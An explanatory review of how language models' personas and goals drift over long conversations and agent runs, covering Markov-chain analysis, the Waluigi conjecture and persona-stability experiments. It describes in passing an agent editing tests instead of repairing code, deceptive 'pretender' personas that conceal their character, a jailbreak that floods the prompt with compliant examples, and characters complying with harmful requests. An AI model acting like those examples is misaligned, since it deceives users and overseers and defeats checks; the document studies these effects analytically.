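# Measuring long-run drift among personas and goals in language model conversations and agent runs

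## What drifts, and what a long-run mixture would be

Drift is any change in a language model's measured persona or goal over a long conversation or task, relative to the start or to another reference. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is, and its reply is produced by drawing pieces one after another from those probabilities. Developers usually give a model a persona to express, such as a maths tutor or a support agent, or a job to finish. Many exchanges later, its replies may express a different persona, or its actions may serve a different goal. A switch is a move from one nameable persona or goal to another, as opposed to a gradual slide.

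If a model drifts among personas or goals partly at random, the share of time it spends in each may still settle to a fixed value, regardless of where it started. This matters to anyone who tests a model over a dozen exchanges and then runs it for thousands.

### How a run proceeds

A chat begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and may name a persona, list rules or set a task. The user then sends a first message, and the model replies. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers using Claude, describes each turn as an input phase and an output phase. The input is the whole conversation so far plus the new message, and the output becomes part of the next turn's input. A rollout is one complete run from the starting prompt to the end, and a turn is one reply or action by the model.

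An agent works the same way with fewer people involved. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop." The model issues a search or a command, the result goes into the history, and the model reads the longer history before acting again.

The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout a rollout. Everything else the model has to go on is in its context, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains to users. So drift within a rollout has to come through the text, with random sampling of each reply contributing to it. The model reads a slightly odd reply from turn 5 at turn 6, and again at turn 50 if it is still in the context.

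Early turns may no longer be in the context window, the text a model can read when it produces its next output. Current Claude models have a limit of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first. Long runs more often rely on compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary so that the run can continue. The application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise everything so far, replaces the history with the summary, and then passes the message on. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep the last few turns word for word and summarise only the older ones. In Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but leaves out redundant tool output, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A remark at turn 3 that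 set the tone of the conversation may not be kept.

With stored memory, the model writes notes to a file outside the context window, and the software puts them back in later, sometimes at the start of a new conversation. In Anthropic's example, an agent playing Pokémon reads its own notes after each reset and continues a training plan that had already run for over a thousand steps. The first turn of a rollout with stored memory therefore already contains text from earlier rollouts.

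Behaviour could also change with length because recall gets worse. Anthropic reports that models recall information from the context window less accurately as it fills, and that this decline is gradual and occurs to some degree in all models. If the same applies to instructions about character, a persona could fade simply because its description is a few lines in a very long text. The finding is about recall, though, and experiments are needed to test whether it applies to personas.

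### Persona and goal as inferences

A persona here means the character, with its traits and manner, that a model's replies express at a given point. Observers can't see it directly, so they infer it from the replies, either by asking the model set questions or by having people or another model grade the transcript. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short essay for general readers, distinguishes personas from the AI system that produces them, much as one can discuss Hamlet's psychology without supposing that Hamlet exists.

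A goal is likewise inferred, in this case from an agent's actions. It is the objective those actions serve, which may differ from the one the developer assigned. Suppose a developer tells an agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent can do this by repairing the program or by editing the tests, so an observer has to examine its actions, often many of them, to tell which objective they serve. An agent may also stay courteous to the last turn while its actions serve something nobody asked for, so goal and persona have to be measured separately.

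*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the most explicit argument that a model has several personas to move between, and credits the general idea to earlier writers. The first phase of training teaches a model to predict text from a vast corpus. Predicting what people and fictional characters will write next requires simulating them, so the model learns a distribution over personas. Later training uses dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". Each example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is, so personas that would have given the rewarded answer gain weight and the others lose it.

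What comes out is still a distribution. The text of a conversation narrows it further, roughly by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{text}) \propto P(\text{persona}) \times P(\text{text} \mid \text{persona})$$

In one kind of attack on chatbots, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues explain the attack by treating these examples as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. They also cite training results that are otherwise hard to explain. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code also expresses a wish to harm people, which makes sense if the training raised the weight of malicious characters.

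This is a good reason to speak of a mixture of personas, but a weaker reason to expect movement between them. Taken literally, the formula assumes one fixed persona behind each rollout. The model draws its reply from its current probabilities, then updates them using that reply as evidence. On average, these updates don't change the probabilities. Each rollout would settle into one persona, while the share of rollouts in each persona stayed the same. A user's messages could still shift the average, since the model doesn't generate them. But the formula alone doesn't explain why a rollout would keep switching personas without outside input.

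Marks and colleagues discuss two speculative ways a model's persona could change. The model may learn in training a simple routing mechanism that swaps personas when some condition holds, such as the user seeming bored. Or it may simulate a whole story, and in some stories a helpful character goes bad. Routing also shows how hard it can be to infer a persona switch from behaviour. A model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics might express a persona who knows and lies, or it might switch, for that question only, to a persona whose knowledge stops in 2020. Both could produce the same transcript, although only the second involves a switch.

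Proponents of the persona selection model do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character across contexts, or that a language model always stays in character. Some chatbots, when asked to repeat one word many times, end up producing text that resembles raw training data. Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it explains all of their behaviour or that it will remain as good a fit when later training grows. Later training might give a language model goals that belong to no persona, and a full account of the personas would then miss part of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues had not found the persona selection model a weaker guide during 2025, when such training expanded a great deal, but they call this an intuitive judgement.

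### A two-state example

The simplest mathematical description of switching is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Let state A be the assigned persona and state B some other one. At each turn a rollout in A moves to B with probability 0.02, and a rollout in B returns to A with probability 0.10. The transition matrix collects these numbers, with a row for the present state and a column for the next:

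$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.02 \\ 0.10 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

Stays in A last 50 turns on average and stays in B last 10, so the chance of leaving on any turn is 0.02 for A and 0.10 for B. In the long run, switches from A to B must be as frequent as switches from B to A, so A's share times 0.02 equals B's share times 0.10. That puts B's share at 0.02/0.12, or about 17%, and A's at about 83%. These shares are the long-run mixture, or stationary distribution, which is the proportion of time spent in each state once the starting point no longer matters.

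How fast a rollout gets there is a separate matter. Write $b_t$ for the probability of being in B after $t$ turns. Then

$$b_t = \tfrac{1}{6} + \left(b_0 - \tfrac{1}{6}\right) \times 0.88^t$$

where 0.88 is one minus the sum of the two switching probabilities. The gap from the long-run share shrinks by that factor each turn, and halves in between five and six turns. Starting from A, B's share after ten turns is about 12%. The mixing time is the number of turns before the starting point stops mattering, to a stated accuracy. To come within one percentage point of the long-run mixture from either start, this chain needs 35 turns.

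Dividing both switching probabilities by 100 keeps their ratio, and therefore the long-run mixture, the same. But the gap from that mixture is now multiplied by 0.9988 each turn, so closing half of it takes about 577 turns, and the mixing time rises from 35 turns to nearly 3,700.

| Share in B after | 10 turns | 100 turns | 1,000 turns | 5,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chain, from A | 12% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
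| Faster chain, from B | 40% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Slower chain, from A | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 17% |
| Slower chain, from B | 99% | 91% | 42% | 17% |

Over a long enough deployment, persona A would be absent a sixth of the time in the slower chain. But someone who runs that chain a hundred times from A, for ten turns each, has about an 82% chance of never seeing a switch, and would then naturally conclude that the persona is stable.

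Short tests can mislead in the other direction too. If the faster chain's probability of return is set to zero, B becomes an absorbing state, one the process never leaves. The hazard, meaning the probability of a switch at a given turn if none has happened before, is still 0.02. After ten turns B's share is 18%, close to the 12% in the chain with returns. After a hundred turns it is 87%, and it keeps rising toward 100%. The two chains differ only in what happens after a rollout reaches B, so a test that stops at the first switch cannot distinguish them.

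In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) fitted chains of this size to narrower behaviours than personas. They ran 20-turn conversations with three open models and marked whether each reply showed a behaviour such as refusal. On one set of harmful requests, a refusal followed a refusal with probability 0.90, and a non-refusal followed a non-refusal with probability 0.67. The same algebra gives a long-run refusal share of about 77%, close to the observed 73%. The starting state's influence is multiplied by 0.57 each turn, so little of it remains after a few turns.

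Some of this persistence probably comes from the questions. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and similar requests tend to draw similar answers whatever came before. For one model, they also compared answers to the same question after different preceding states, using only questions that had drawn both kinds of answer. The answers still depended on the previous reply, but much less. For the refusal set above, the factor is about 0.17. Replies two and three turns back also had a small influence, which a chain with only two states cannot represent. The full state of a language model is all the text in its window, and a label such as "A" or "refusing" is a coarse summary of it.

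A coarse summary can still predict well. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) models answer changes on maths questions as a Markov chain. The chain's predicted accuracy at turn ten was within 0.38% of the true figure for GPT-4.1-nano and within 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is a fair test of the chain up to turn ten, but it could miss slow movement of the kind in the table's lower rows.

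### Three claims that need different evidence

When people say a model "settles into" a persona, they may mean that its behaviour changes as a conversation or agent run gets longer, that the change levels off, or that the level it reaches does not depend on how the conversation or run started. Each of these can be true without the ones after it.

To show that behaviour changes, it is enough to take the same measurement at early and late turns of many rollouts and find a larger difference than chance would produce. The requests at those turns have to be comparable, or the difference may only reflect users asking harder things later on. Placing the same test questions at randomly chosen turns makes the requests comparable.

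Showing that the change has levelled off takes longer. The average over many rollouts has to hold steady across several late stretches, in runs much longer than the period in which it was changing. A flat line alone is weak evidence, because the slower chain also looks flat for its first hundred turns, at a level near zero. The change may also never level off, because the switching probabilities may themselves shift as the history grows, or jump when compaction rewrites it, and the average would then change too.

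A steady average of one-sixth in B could mean that every rollout spends a sixth of its time there, or that a sixth of the rollouts are stuck there permanently. We can only distinguish the two by following individual rollouts over time. A company with one agent on a months-long job would see occasional lapses in the first case, but would have a one-in-six chance of an agent stuck in B in the second.

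Long-run shares are independent of the start only if rollouts that begin in different states end up with the same shares, as they do in the last column of the table. Shares can level off without meeting this condition. Suppose A moves to B or to a third persona C with probability 0.01 each per turn, and B and C are both absorbing. Rollouts from A level off at half in B and half in C, while rollouts from B stay in B, so the final shares depend on the start. When rollouts from different starts move into the same region of behaviour and stay there, that region is an attractor.

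To test whether the effect of a rollout's start fades, a comparison should keep the system prompt fixed and vary the early turns, for example by inserting a history in which the model has already been replying as persona B. Giving one group of rollouts a system prompt for persona A and another a prompt for persona B doesn't test this. Unless something removes it, the system prompt is in the window at every turn, so the two groups have different transition probabilities throughout. They may well end at different levels whether or not the effect of the start fades.

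## Whether theory guarantees a long-run mixture

A language model with a finite context window and ordinary random sampling provably has a unique long-run mixture if it generates text forever without outside input. This mixture is over strings of text, so applying the result to personas takes further assumptions, several of which fail in real deployments. The theorem also gives no useful limit on how long the model takes to reach the mixture.

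### The window as the state

In the theorem, the state is the whole text in the context window, not a persona label. Nardo set out this idea in a 2023 blog post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) gives the proofs.

Each step adds one sampled token to the end of the text, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. With a vocabulary of 0 and 1 and a window of three tokens, the text 011 can become only 110 or 111. Since the model's parameters are fixed, the probabilities depend only on the current window.

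This chain is finite but enormous. Nardo's example is GPT-3, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048 tokens. That allows about $10^{9628}$ different full windows, each of which can lead directly to only 50,257 others.

The long-run mixture is unique because of the way models turn scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, the usual formula, called softmax, is

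$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random when it is high and more predictable when it is low. As long as $\tau$ is above zero, every token has some chance of coming next, however absurd it would be. With a window of $K$ tokens, any text can therefore turn into any full window in exactly $K$ steps, if the software happens to draw the right tokens in order. So no full window is cut off from the others. A window with one token repeated throughout can also follow itself, which rules out a chain that cycles for ever in a fixed rhythm. By a standard result, Zekri and colleagues conclude, such a chain has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it from every prompt.

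This would no longer hold if some tokens had zero probability. Many systems discard all but the most likely tokens before sampling, and the windows may then fall into separate groups with no way to get from one to another. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so every run ends in a repeating cycle that depends on the prompt. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) describes a similar effect across generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. In the simplest version, a rare word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next. But these models give unseen words zero probability, so if each generation's output fully replaces the last, a word missing from one generation's output never returns.

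### How long convergence could take

Zekri and colleagues also bound the distance from the long-run mixture. Let $Q^n(x,y)$ be the probability that window $x$ has become window $y$ after $n$ tokens, and $\pi(y)$ the long-run share of $y$. For $n$ of at least $K$,

$$|Q^n(x,y) - \pi(y)| \le (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability with which any full window turns into any other in $K$ tokens.

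That smallest probability, $\varepsilon$, is at most $1/T^K$, because a vocabulary of $T$ tokens allows $T^K$ full windows and their probabilities sum to one. For GPT-3 this limit is about $10^{-9628}$, and the bound needs more than $10^{9627}$ windows of text to fall by half. Zekri and colleagues plot the bound for three real models with $\varepsilon$ set to $10^{-6}$. Even with a window of two tokens, a vocabulary the size of GPT-3's would make $\varepsilon$ smaller than that. The curves illustrate the formula rather than measure how fast any of the three models converges.

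Such a weak bound doesn't imply slow convergence, though. A program that drew every token uniformly at random would keep no trace of its starting text after one window, yet its bound would be just as weak. The theorem also allows a persona's share to settle long before the probabilities of individual strings do, or to take far longer than any run if the model rarely switches personas.

Zekri and colleagues measured convergence times only for a very small model. They trained it on a sequence of 40 binary digits, in which each digit depended on the three before it, and computed the full transition matrix for its 14 possible texts. The chain converged in about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and about 30 steps at 2, but at 0.2 it had not converged after a million. If a low temperature can slow convergence this much in a chain of 14 texts, a developer who lowers the temperature to make a persona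 more consistent may also make any lapse last longer.

A simpler difficulty is that text keeps getting longer until the window is full, so every text shorter than the window has a long-run share of zero. A 500,000-token conversation with a model that can hold a million tokens never reaches a state that counts in the mixture. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, made a related objection in a comment on Nardo's post, predicting that basically all the interesting behaviour would happen within the 32,000 tokens that GPT-4 could then hold. Nardo replied that someone would find a use for a window of any size. Long agent runs now outgrow million-token windows, but they usually rely on compaction, while the theorem assumes that the window drops one token at a time.

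### From strings to personas

If an observer could read any window and name the persona it expresses, persona B's long-run share would be the sum of the long-run shares of all windows labeled B. In this sense, the theorem gives personas a long-run mixture, however the observer assigns the labels. Nobody could find that mixture by counting windows, because a run of a million tokens passes through at most a million of them.

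Much of the mixture might contain no persona at all. Nardo points out that a window full of zeros almost always leads to another zero, which leaves the window unchanged. A text that repeats "the dog and" cycles through three windows. Under softmax, a model can escape either loop, but it may stay there for a very long time, and one commenter expected every run to end in a "mumble loop". Zekri and colleagues instead expect a mixture that reflects how often tokens occurred in training. Their evidence is the 14-text miniature, whose long-run mixture favoured the texts it had seen in training. No one has computed the mixture for a large model, so it is unclear how much of it would be recognisable conversation.

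Fitting a chain to persona labels raises another problem. Suppose we record only whether each turn shows A or B. These labels are sure to form a Markov chain only if every window labelled B has the same total probability of moving to A, and every window labelled A the same total probability of moving to B. Mathematicians call such a grouping lumpable. For any two windows $x$ and $x'$ in the same group, and any group $H$, it requires

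$$\sum_{y \in H} Q(x,y) = \sum_{y \in H} Q(x',y)$$

with $Q$ now covering one turn. Language models give us little reason to expect this. A window in which B appeared one turn ago gets the same label as a window with fifty turns of B, but the longer record gives the model much more of B to continue.

The estimate can be far off. Suppose a rollout in A enters a shallow form of B with probability 0.02 per turn. From shallow B, it returns to A with probability 0.30 and moves to a deep form with probability 0.05. From deep B, it returns to A with probability 0.01. In the long run, B takes up about 26% of turns, and most of those are deep. If we run this process thousands of times from A, for ten turns each, and fit a two-state chain to the labels, the fitted probability of return is about 0.26, which puts B's long-run share at 7%.

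Very long runs would help, but more ten-turn runs would not, because deep B hardly occurs in runs that short. Entries to B and exits from it have to balance over time, so even the wrong two-state chain gets the long-run share right if the data cover enough of both. It would still give the wrong estimate of how long a rollout can stay in B. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back had a small influence even on a behaviour as simple as refusal, which suggests that such hidden depth is a realistic worry.

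The same model probabilities can be described as mixtures of different personas. Nardo imagines a prompt about 100 coin tosses, after which a model gives nearly all sequences equal probability but gives all heads and all tails about 5% each. This could be a fair coin mixed with two heavily biased ones, or a single odd coin that behaves fairly about 90% of the time. Both descriptions give the text identical probabilities. Nardo hoped to find an objective way to choose between such descriptions and offered an analogy with quantum mechanics, but the post leaves the problem open. Anyone measuring personas therefore has to choose the labels and defend that choice.

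### Users, tools and compaction

The theorem covers text that a model writes alone. In a chat, the user writes part of the text, so the future depends on the user's memory, mood and purposes as well as on the context window. A user who asks for a recipe on Monday and legal advice on Tuesday changes the transition probabilities, so the conversation may have no fixed mixture to approach. The theorem would apply again if a second model replaced the user, as long as both models had finite windows and nothing else entered the conversation. Self-play experiments, in which two copies of the same model talk to each other, therefore come closest to meeting the theorem's conditions.

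Agents depart further from the theory's assumptions. When an agent edits files, the files become part of the state because their contents affect what it reads later. Some changes can't be reversed. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database will never return to a state in which the database existed. Most runs also end, because models produce a special marker when they finish a document or reply, and the software usually stops there. Tomek Korbak, an AI safety researcher, noted in a comment on Nardo's post that training teaches a model to disregard everything before the end-of-document marker. If a model kept writing past the marker, which deployed systems don't allow, each marker would erase the current persona, and the starting point might stop mattering quite soon.

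Other commenters disputed the deletion rule. One pointed out that OpenAI's API, as of 2023, returned an error when the text was too long and left the developer to decide what to remove. That commenter's own software summarised the oldest messages. Another observed that a program could keep the opening text permanently and delete the text just after it, as chatbots presumably do with their hidden instructions. The result is still a Markov chain, but with a separate long-run mixture for each opening text.

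The basic argument also holds if compaction runs automatically. The summary depends only on the text being summarised, and under softmax any summary has some chance of appearing, so all rollouts can reach the same states and each system prompt still has one long-run mixture. That mixture may be quite different from the one under deletion, though, because deletion removes a lapse after a fixed number of tokens, while a summary may omit it at the next compaction or may record that the assistant has become sarcastic, which every later summary may then repeat.

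### The conjecture that rebellious personas win

Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) gave an early argument about long-run persona drift. A "luigi" is a character who really has the traits the developer asked for. A "waluigi", named after Luigi's troublemaking rival in Nintendo's games, only pretends to have them. Nardo conjectured that waluigis are attractors.

Nardo's example is a chatbot called Bob, prompted to say that he hates croissants. Bob may be sincere, or he may secretly love croissants and be pretending to hate them to deceive a hostile regime. The model's predictions mix the two. If Bob declares that he loves croissants, the sincere Bob becomes so unlikely that he drops out of the mixture. But nothing Bob says can rule out the pretender, because the pretender imitates the sincere Bob. Nardo therefore argued that a long enough conversation will end with the pretender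 revealing himself.

Readers objected that a Bayesian predictor should not drift like this. Every loyal line is weak evidence that Bob is sincere, so the chance that the next line exposes him keeps shrinking. If it shrinks fast enough, the total chance of exposure may stay below 100%, however long the conversation runs. Nardo accepted that this might be right. Other readers defended the conjecture by pointing to the finite context window. Old lines drop out of it, so the evidence for sincerity can build up only so far, and a single confession is enough to overturn it.

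Nardo argues in a later post that a model's updates on its own text leave its persona probabilities unchanged on average only if its context is unlimited. A finite window breaks this rule because the effect of dropping earlier text is sometimes predictable. In the text 311101011, for example, the initial 3 is evidence against the idea that the author is writing only zeros and ones. When the 3 drops out of the window, the probability of that idea predictably rises.

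The post also contains a toy model that makes the conjecture easy to test. There are two characters and two kinds of token, friendly and unfriendly. The sincere character always prints the friendly token. The deceptive character has a prior probability $w$ of 0.1. While the window contains no unfriendly token, it prints one with probability $p$, also 0.1. Once the window contains one, it prints nothing else. If the window holds $k$ friendly tokens and no others, Bayes' rule gives the hazard, the probability that the next token is unfriendly:

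$$h_k = \frac{p\,w\,(1-p)^k}{(1-w) + w\,(1-p)^k}$$

With unlimited context, $k$ keeps growing, and the hazard falls so quickly that the deceptive character has only a 10% chance of ever revealing itself. That is its prior, as the objectors said it should be. With a finite window, the hazard stops falling when the window is full. For a window of 20 tokens it levels off at about 0.0013. Any constant hazard above zero makes exposure certain eventually, so the conjecture's defenders were right about this as well. The expected wait from a full window of friendly tokens is

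$$\frac{1}{h_k} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1-w}{w\,p\,(1-p)^k}$$

which comes to about 750 tokens for a window of 20 and 17,500 for a window of 50. For 100 tokens it is 3.4 million. For GPT-3's window it is around $5 \times 10^{95}$, and "eventually" no longer means anything in practice.

Waits that long depend on a pretender who would normally slip within about ten tokens. Good behavior is weaker evidence against a pretender who slips less often. If $p$ is one in a million and the window holds a million tokens, the expected wait is about 25 million tokens, or 25 windows, which a long-running agent might well produce. In the comments, Nardo suggested that training would have eliminated pretenders who slip easily and left only those who wait for a particular phrase. In that case, the number of tokens matters much less than what the user types. A stricter system prompt that stays in the window would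 help, but only by lowering $w$. Cutting $w$ to 0.001 would lengthen the 750-token wait to about 82,000 tokens.

Korbak raised a different objection to Nardo's toy model. Softmax gives every token some probability, so no state is strictly absorbing and a waluigi can always switch back. Nardo replied that a temperature of zero would make the states exactly absorbing. It would, but the toy chatbot would then never turn unfriendly, because the friendly token is always more likely until an unfriendly one appears. Even lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the wait for the first unfriendly token from 750 tokens to about 561,000.

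We can calculate how much a way back to the sincere character would matter. Suppose the deceptive character, once exposed, still prints a friendly token with probability $q$. After enough friendly tokens in a row, the last unfriendly one leaves the window, and the sincere character becomes possible again. The table gives the long-run share of time in which the window contains an unfriendly token, with $w$ and $p$ still at 0.1.

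| Friendliness after exposure ($q$) | Window of 20 tokens | Window of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the original toy) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 1% |

At 0.9 the deceptive character behaves the same before and after exposure, and its share is close to its prior of 10%. So forgetting alone doesn't make it an attractor. It takes over only if exposure makes it considerably less friendly, and a longer window then makes it more persistent. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo's original argument, leaves open whether exposure has that effect, since it describes rude people as "sometimes rude and sometimes polite". Training could also change the answer. One reader predicted that the Waluigi effect would mostly disappear if developers trained models on conversations in which the assistant recovers from small lapses.

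Nardo later narrowed the conjecture, writing that waluigis are not the only absorbing sets or the most likely ones, with repetitive text as an obvious alternative. Researchers have since found other attractors in conversations between models. It is also unclear which character a given persona would collapse into. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a follow-up post, argues that many traits have no single opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist, an atheist or a nihilist, and a chatbot that answers every question with the same two words has no obvious opposite. Anyone testing the conjecture would have to define in advance what counts as a waluigi.

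The original evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* reports that in a collection of its worst conversations, the chatbot turned rude or hostile and never turned back. But people had collected these conversations because they went badly, and the users often kept provoking the chatbot. One reader who had got ChatGPT to give a forbidden answer found that it behaved well again on the next requests, though this was not a careful test. Someone asked in response whether the well-behaved character might be the waluigi, pretending again. If any polite reply can count as pretence, no transcript could show a waluigi turning back into a luigi. Another reader noticed that waluigis seemed to appear sooner than a limited context window could explain. In the toy model, the probability of exposure before the window fills is below $w$, just as it would be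 with unlimited context. Early outbursts like Bing's would then have little to do with forgetting, and would suggest a high prior for hostile characters or users who drew them out.

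## Experiments on persona drift in long conversations

A language model assigned a character usually expresses it less and less as a conversation goes on, and its replies come to resemble those it gives with no character assigned. Experiments since 2024 support this well because researchers can fix what the user says and ask the same questions early and late in the conversation, which nobody could do with the Bing transcripts. The evidence that the decline levels off is much weaker, and few experiments could show whether the final level depends on the starting point.

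### Asking the same question at every turn

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked the same question, called a probe, at every turn so they could compare early and late replies.

The researchers first had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy acted as the user and the other was the agent under test, each with its own system prompt. After the conversation finished, they went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question, and recorded the agent's new answer. These answers were never added to the conversation, so they couldn't alter it. If the system prompt tells the agent to always reply in French, for example, the probe might ask what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program estimates the probability that the answer is in French. Only some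 of the 100 system prompts describe a character. Others set a language or an answer format, or give the agent facts to remember.

In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the copies followed their own system prompts less and less over eight rounds, and gradually began to follow each other's instead. The decline also appeared in GPT-3.5, and when the copy playing the user had no system prompt. Both models are long out of date, and eight rounds are too few to show a plateau. The experiment couldn't test whether the effect of early turns fades, because each copy's system prompt stayed in its context window throughout.

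Li and colleagues propose that drift is caused by what they call attention decay. To produce a token, a model assigns attention weights to all the earlier tokens, and these weights sum to one. Let $\pi$ be the total weight on the system prompt. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, $\pi$ stayed nearly constant while the agent wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one reply and the next. If attention were spread evenly over the text, $\pi$ would instead have fallen smoothly with every token. They explain the pattern with an idealised model in which the agent's own words stay close to the directions set by the prompt, while the user's words come from outside and widen the range of directions. They acknowledge that they have shown only that attention decay and drift occur together.

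Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention to a power below one,

$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

and scales down the weights on everything else so that the total is still one. With $k$ at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Stronger settings also cost accuracy on a general-knowledge test given partway through the conversation. For a given loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the agent to its instructions at least as well as repeating the system prompt before user messages. But its advantage came early in the conversation, and repetition worked better in the later rounds, where drift is the bigger problem.

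In the other early experiment, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had each of nine models discuss 36 personal questions from a psychology study with a copy of itself, and used psychological questionnaires to track changes. Surprisingly, larger models drifted more. Assigning a persona did not reliably reduce the drift, though they tried this only with the two models that had drifted most.

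Some of the drift in paired chats may come from the pairing itself. Chat software labels each message as coming from a "user" or an "assistant", which can confuse a model that is playing the person who asks for help. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) tested a different labelling, in which each model sees its own messages marked as its own and the rest as its partner's. They asked the model playing a client about its concerns, emotions and motivations, once before the dialogue and again at later turns. They then converted each answer $A$ into a vector $E(A)$ that represents its meaning and computed

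$$\text{drift}_t = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0),\, E(A_t)\big)$$

Under the standard labels, this distance grew gradually over the conversation, which ended after at most 20 messages, again too soon to show a plateau. Relabelling reduced the distance for all three models tested, although one model's answers about motivation did not reliably improve. An anxious client ought to feel calmer after good advice, but the measure counts this as drift because it compares later answers with the first.

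### A hundred turns in character

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, replaced the second chatbot with fixed lists of 102 user messages, so the model's replies could no longer influence what the user said. Their dialogues are longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They tested seven models, from small Gemma and Qwen models to Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing eight fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. They also ran each model with no character as a baseline.

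The experiments used two kinds of dialogue. In the persona-directed kind, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, its values or its favourite book. In the goal-oriented kind, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. Here the model had to stay in character while doing an unrelated task, as a tutor or support agent would.

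Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated each 100-turn dialogue once, because holding a fresh one for each of thousands of test questions would be far too expensive. They cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no turns to the full length, and had the model answer every test question separately after each of these histories, so no answer affected any other. The tests covered personality, knowledge of the character's life, ordinary instructions, precise formatting rules and safety.

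Another language model graded most of the answers. One of the researchers checked 250 of its ratings. The researcher and the model agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was a refusal, but only slightly more than chance on which of two answers to an ordinary instruction was better. The safety results are therefore more trustworthy than the results on general instructions.

Replies became less in character much faster in goal-oriented dialogues than in interviews. In the goal-oriented dialogues, the drop from the start was significant by turn 7, and the replies never recovered. In the interviews, it became significant only in the last stretch. In both kinds of dialogue, answers about the character's own life and expertise got worse, and answers to personality questions moved away from the character's known profile and towards the baseline's.

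The wording of the replies changed in the same direction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program that finds sets of words typical of one group of texts but not another. When Gemini played the boastful Gaston, "Magnificent" was typical of its replies, while the baseline's replies were more likely to contain "As an AI". Over the dialogues, the characters' typical patterns became rarer and the baseline's became more common. After the full dialogue, the program found 41% fewer patterns distinguishing the two. It still found many, so the replies had become more like the baseline's but were not the same.

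Losing the persona improved some other results. At the start, models with a persona followed ordinary instructions less well than the baseline, but in the interviews this gap gradually closed. In the goal-oriented dialogues, quality rose and later fell. It also fell for the baseline, so persona drift can't be the only reason. Models with a persona also scored lower on precise formatting rules, but these scores mostly did not change by more than chance as the dialogues got longer.

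Models in character also complied with more harmful requests than the baseline at first, and refused more harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests then rose towards the baseline as the dialogues went on. When asked how to hurt someone as much as possible, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat answered in character at the start but refused after 102 turns of interview. Refusals of harmless requests rose in the interviews and fell in the goal-oriented dialogues. Whether drift makes a model safer therefore depends partly on whether its default behaviour is safer than the character's, and these characters included several villains.

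Every dialogue fitted easily into the model's context window, so the drift was not caused by deletion of old text. Length alone doesn't explain it either, because the model drifted further from its character in goal-oriented dialogues than in interviews with the same number of tokens. If attention decay is involved, the kind of text that draws attention away from the system prompt must matter as well as the amount.

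Larger models kept their characters better, although even the largest lost some of them. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, who measured something different. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured how well a model keeps a character it is told to play. Choi and colleagues' main experiment assigned no character, so a model could drift by inventing one. Their smaller models often talked about being an AI, while the larger ones talked more about mothers and embarrassing memories. Larger models may be better at taking on a character, whether or not anyone asked for one. This would fit both results, but no experiment has tested it directly.

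Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared each point in the dialogue with the start and did not test whether the decline levels off. Each character kept its own system prompt, so the movement of eight characters towards one baseline is not clean evidence that different starts lead to the same end state. The models ran at a temperature of zero, so the experiment could not measure random switching. The published curves are averages, so a steady decline could mean that every dialogue declines a little or that more and more of them switch abruptly.

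### Reminding the model of its persona

Drift of this kind also affects much newer models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) reported on 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. A second model played the friend. The student and the friend each gave 14 replies per conversation.

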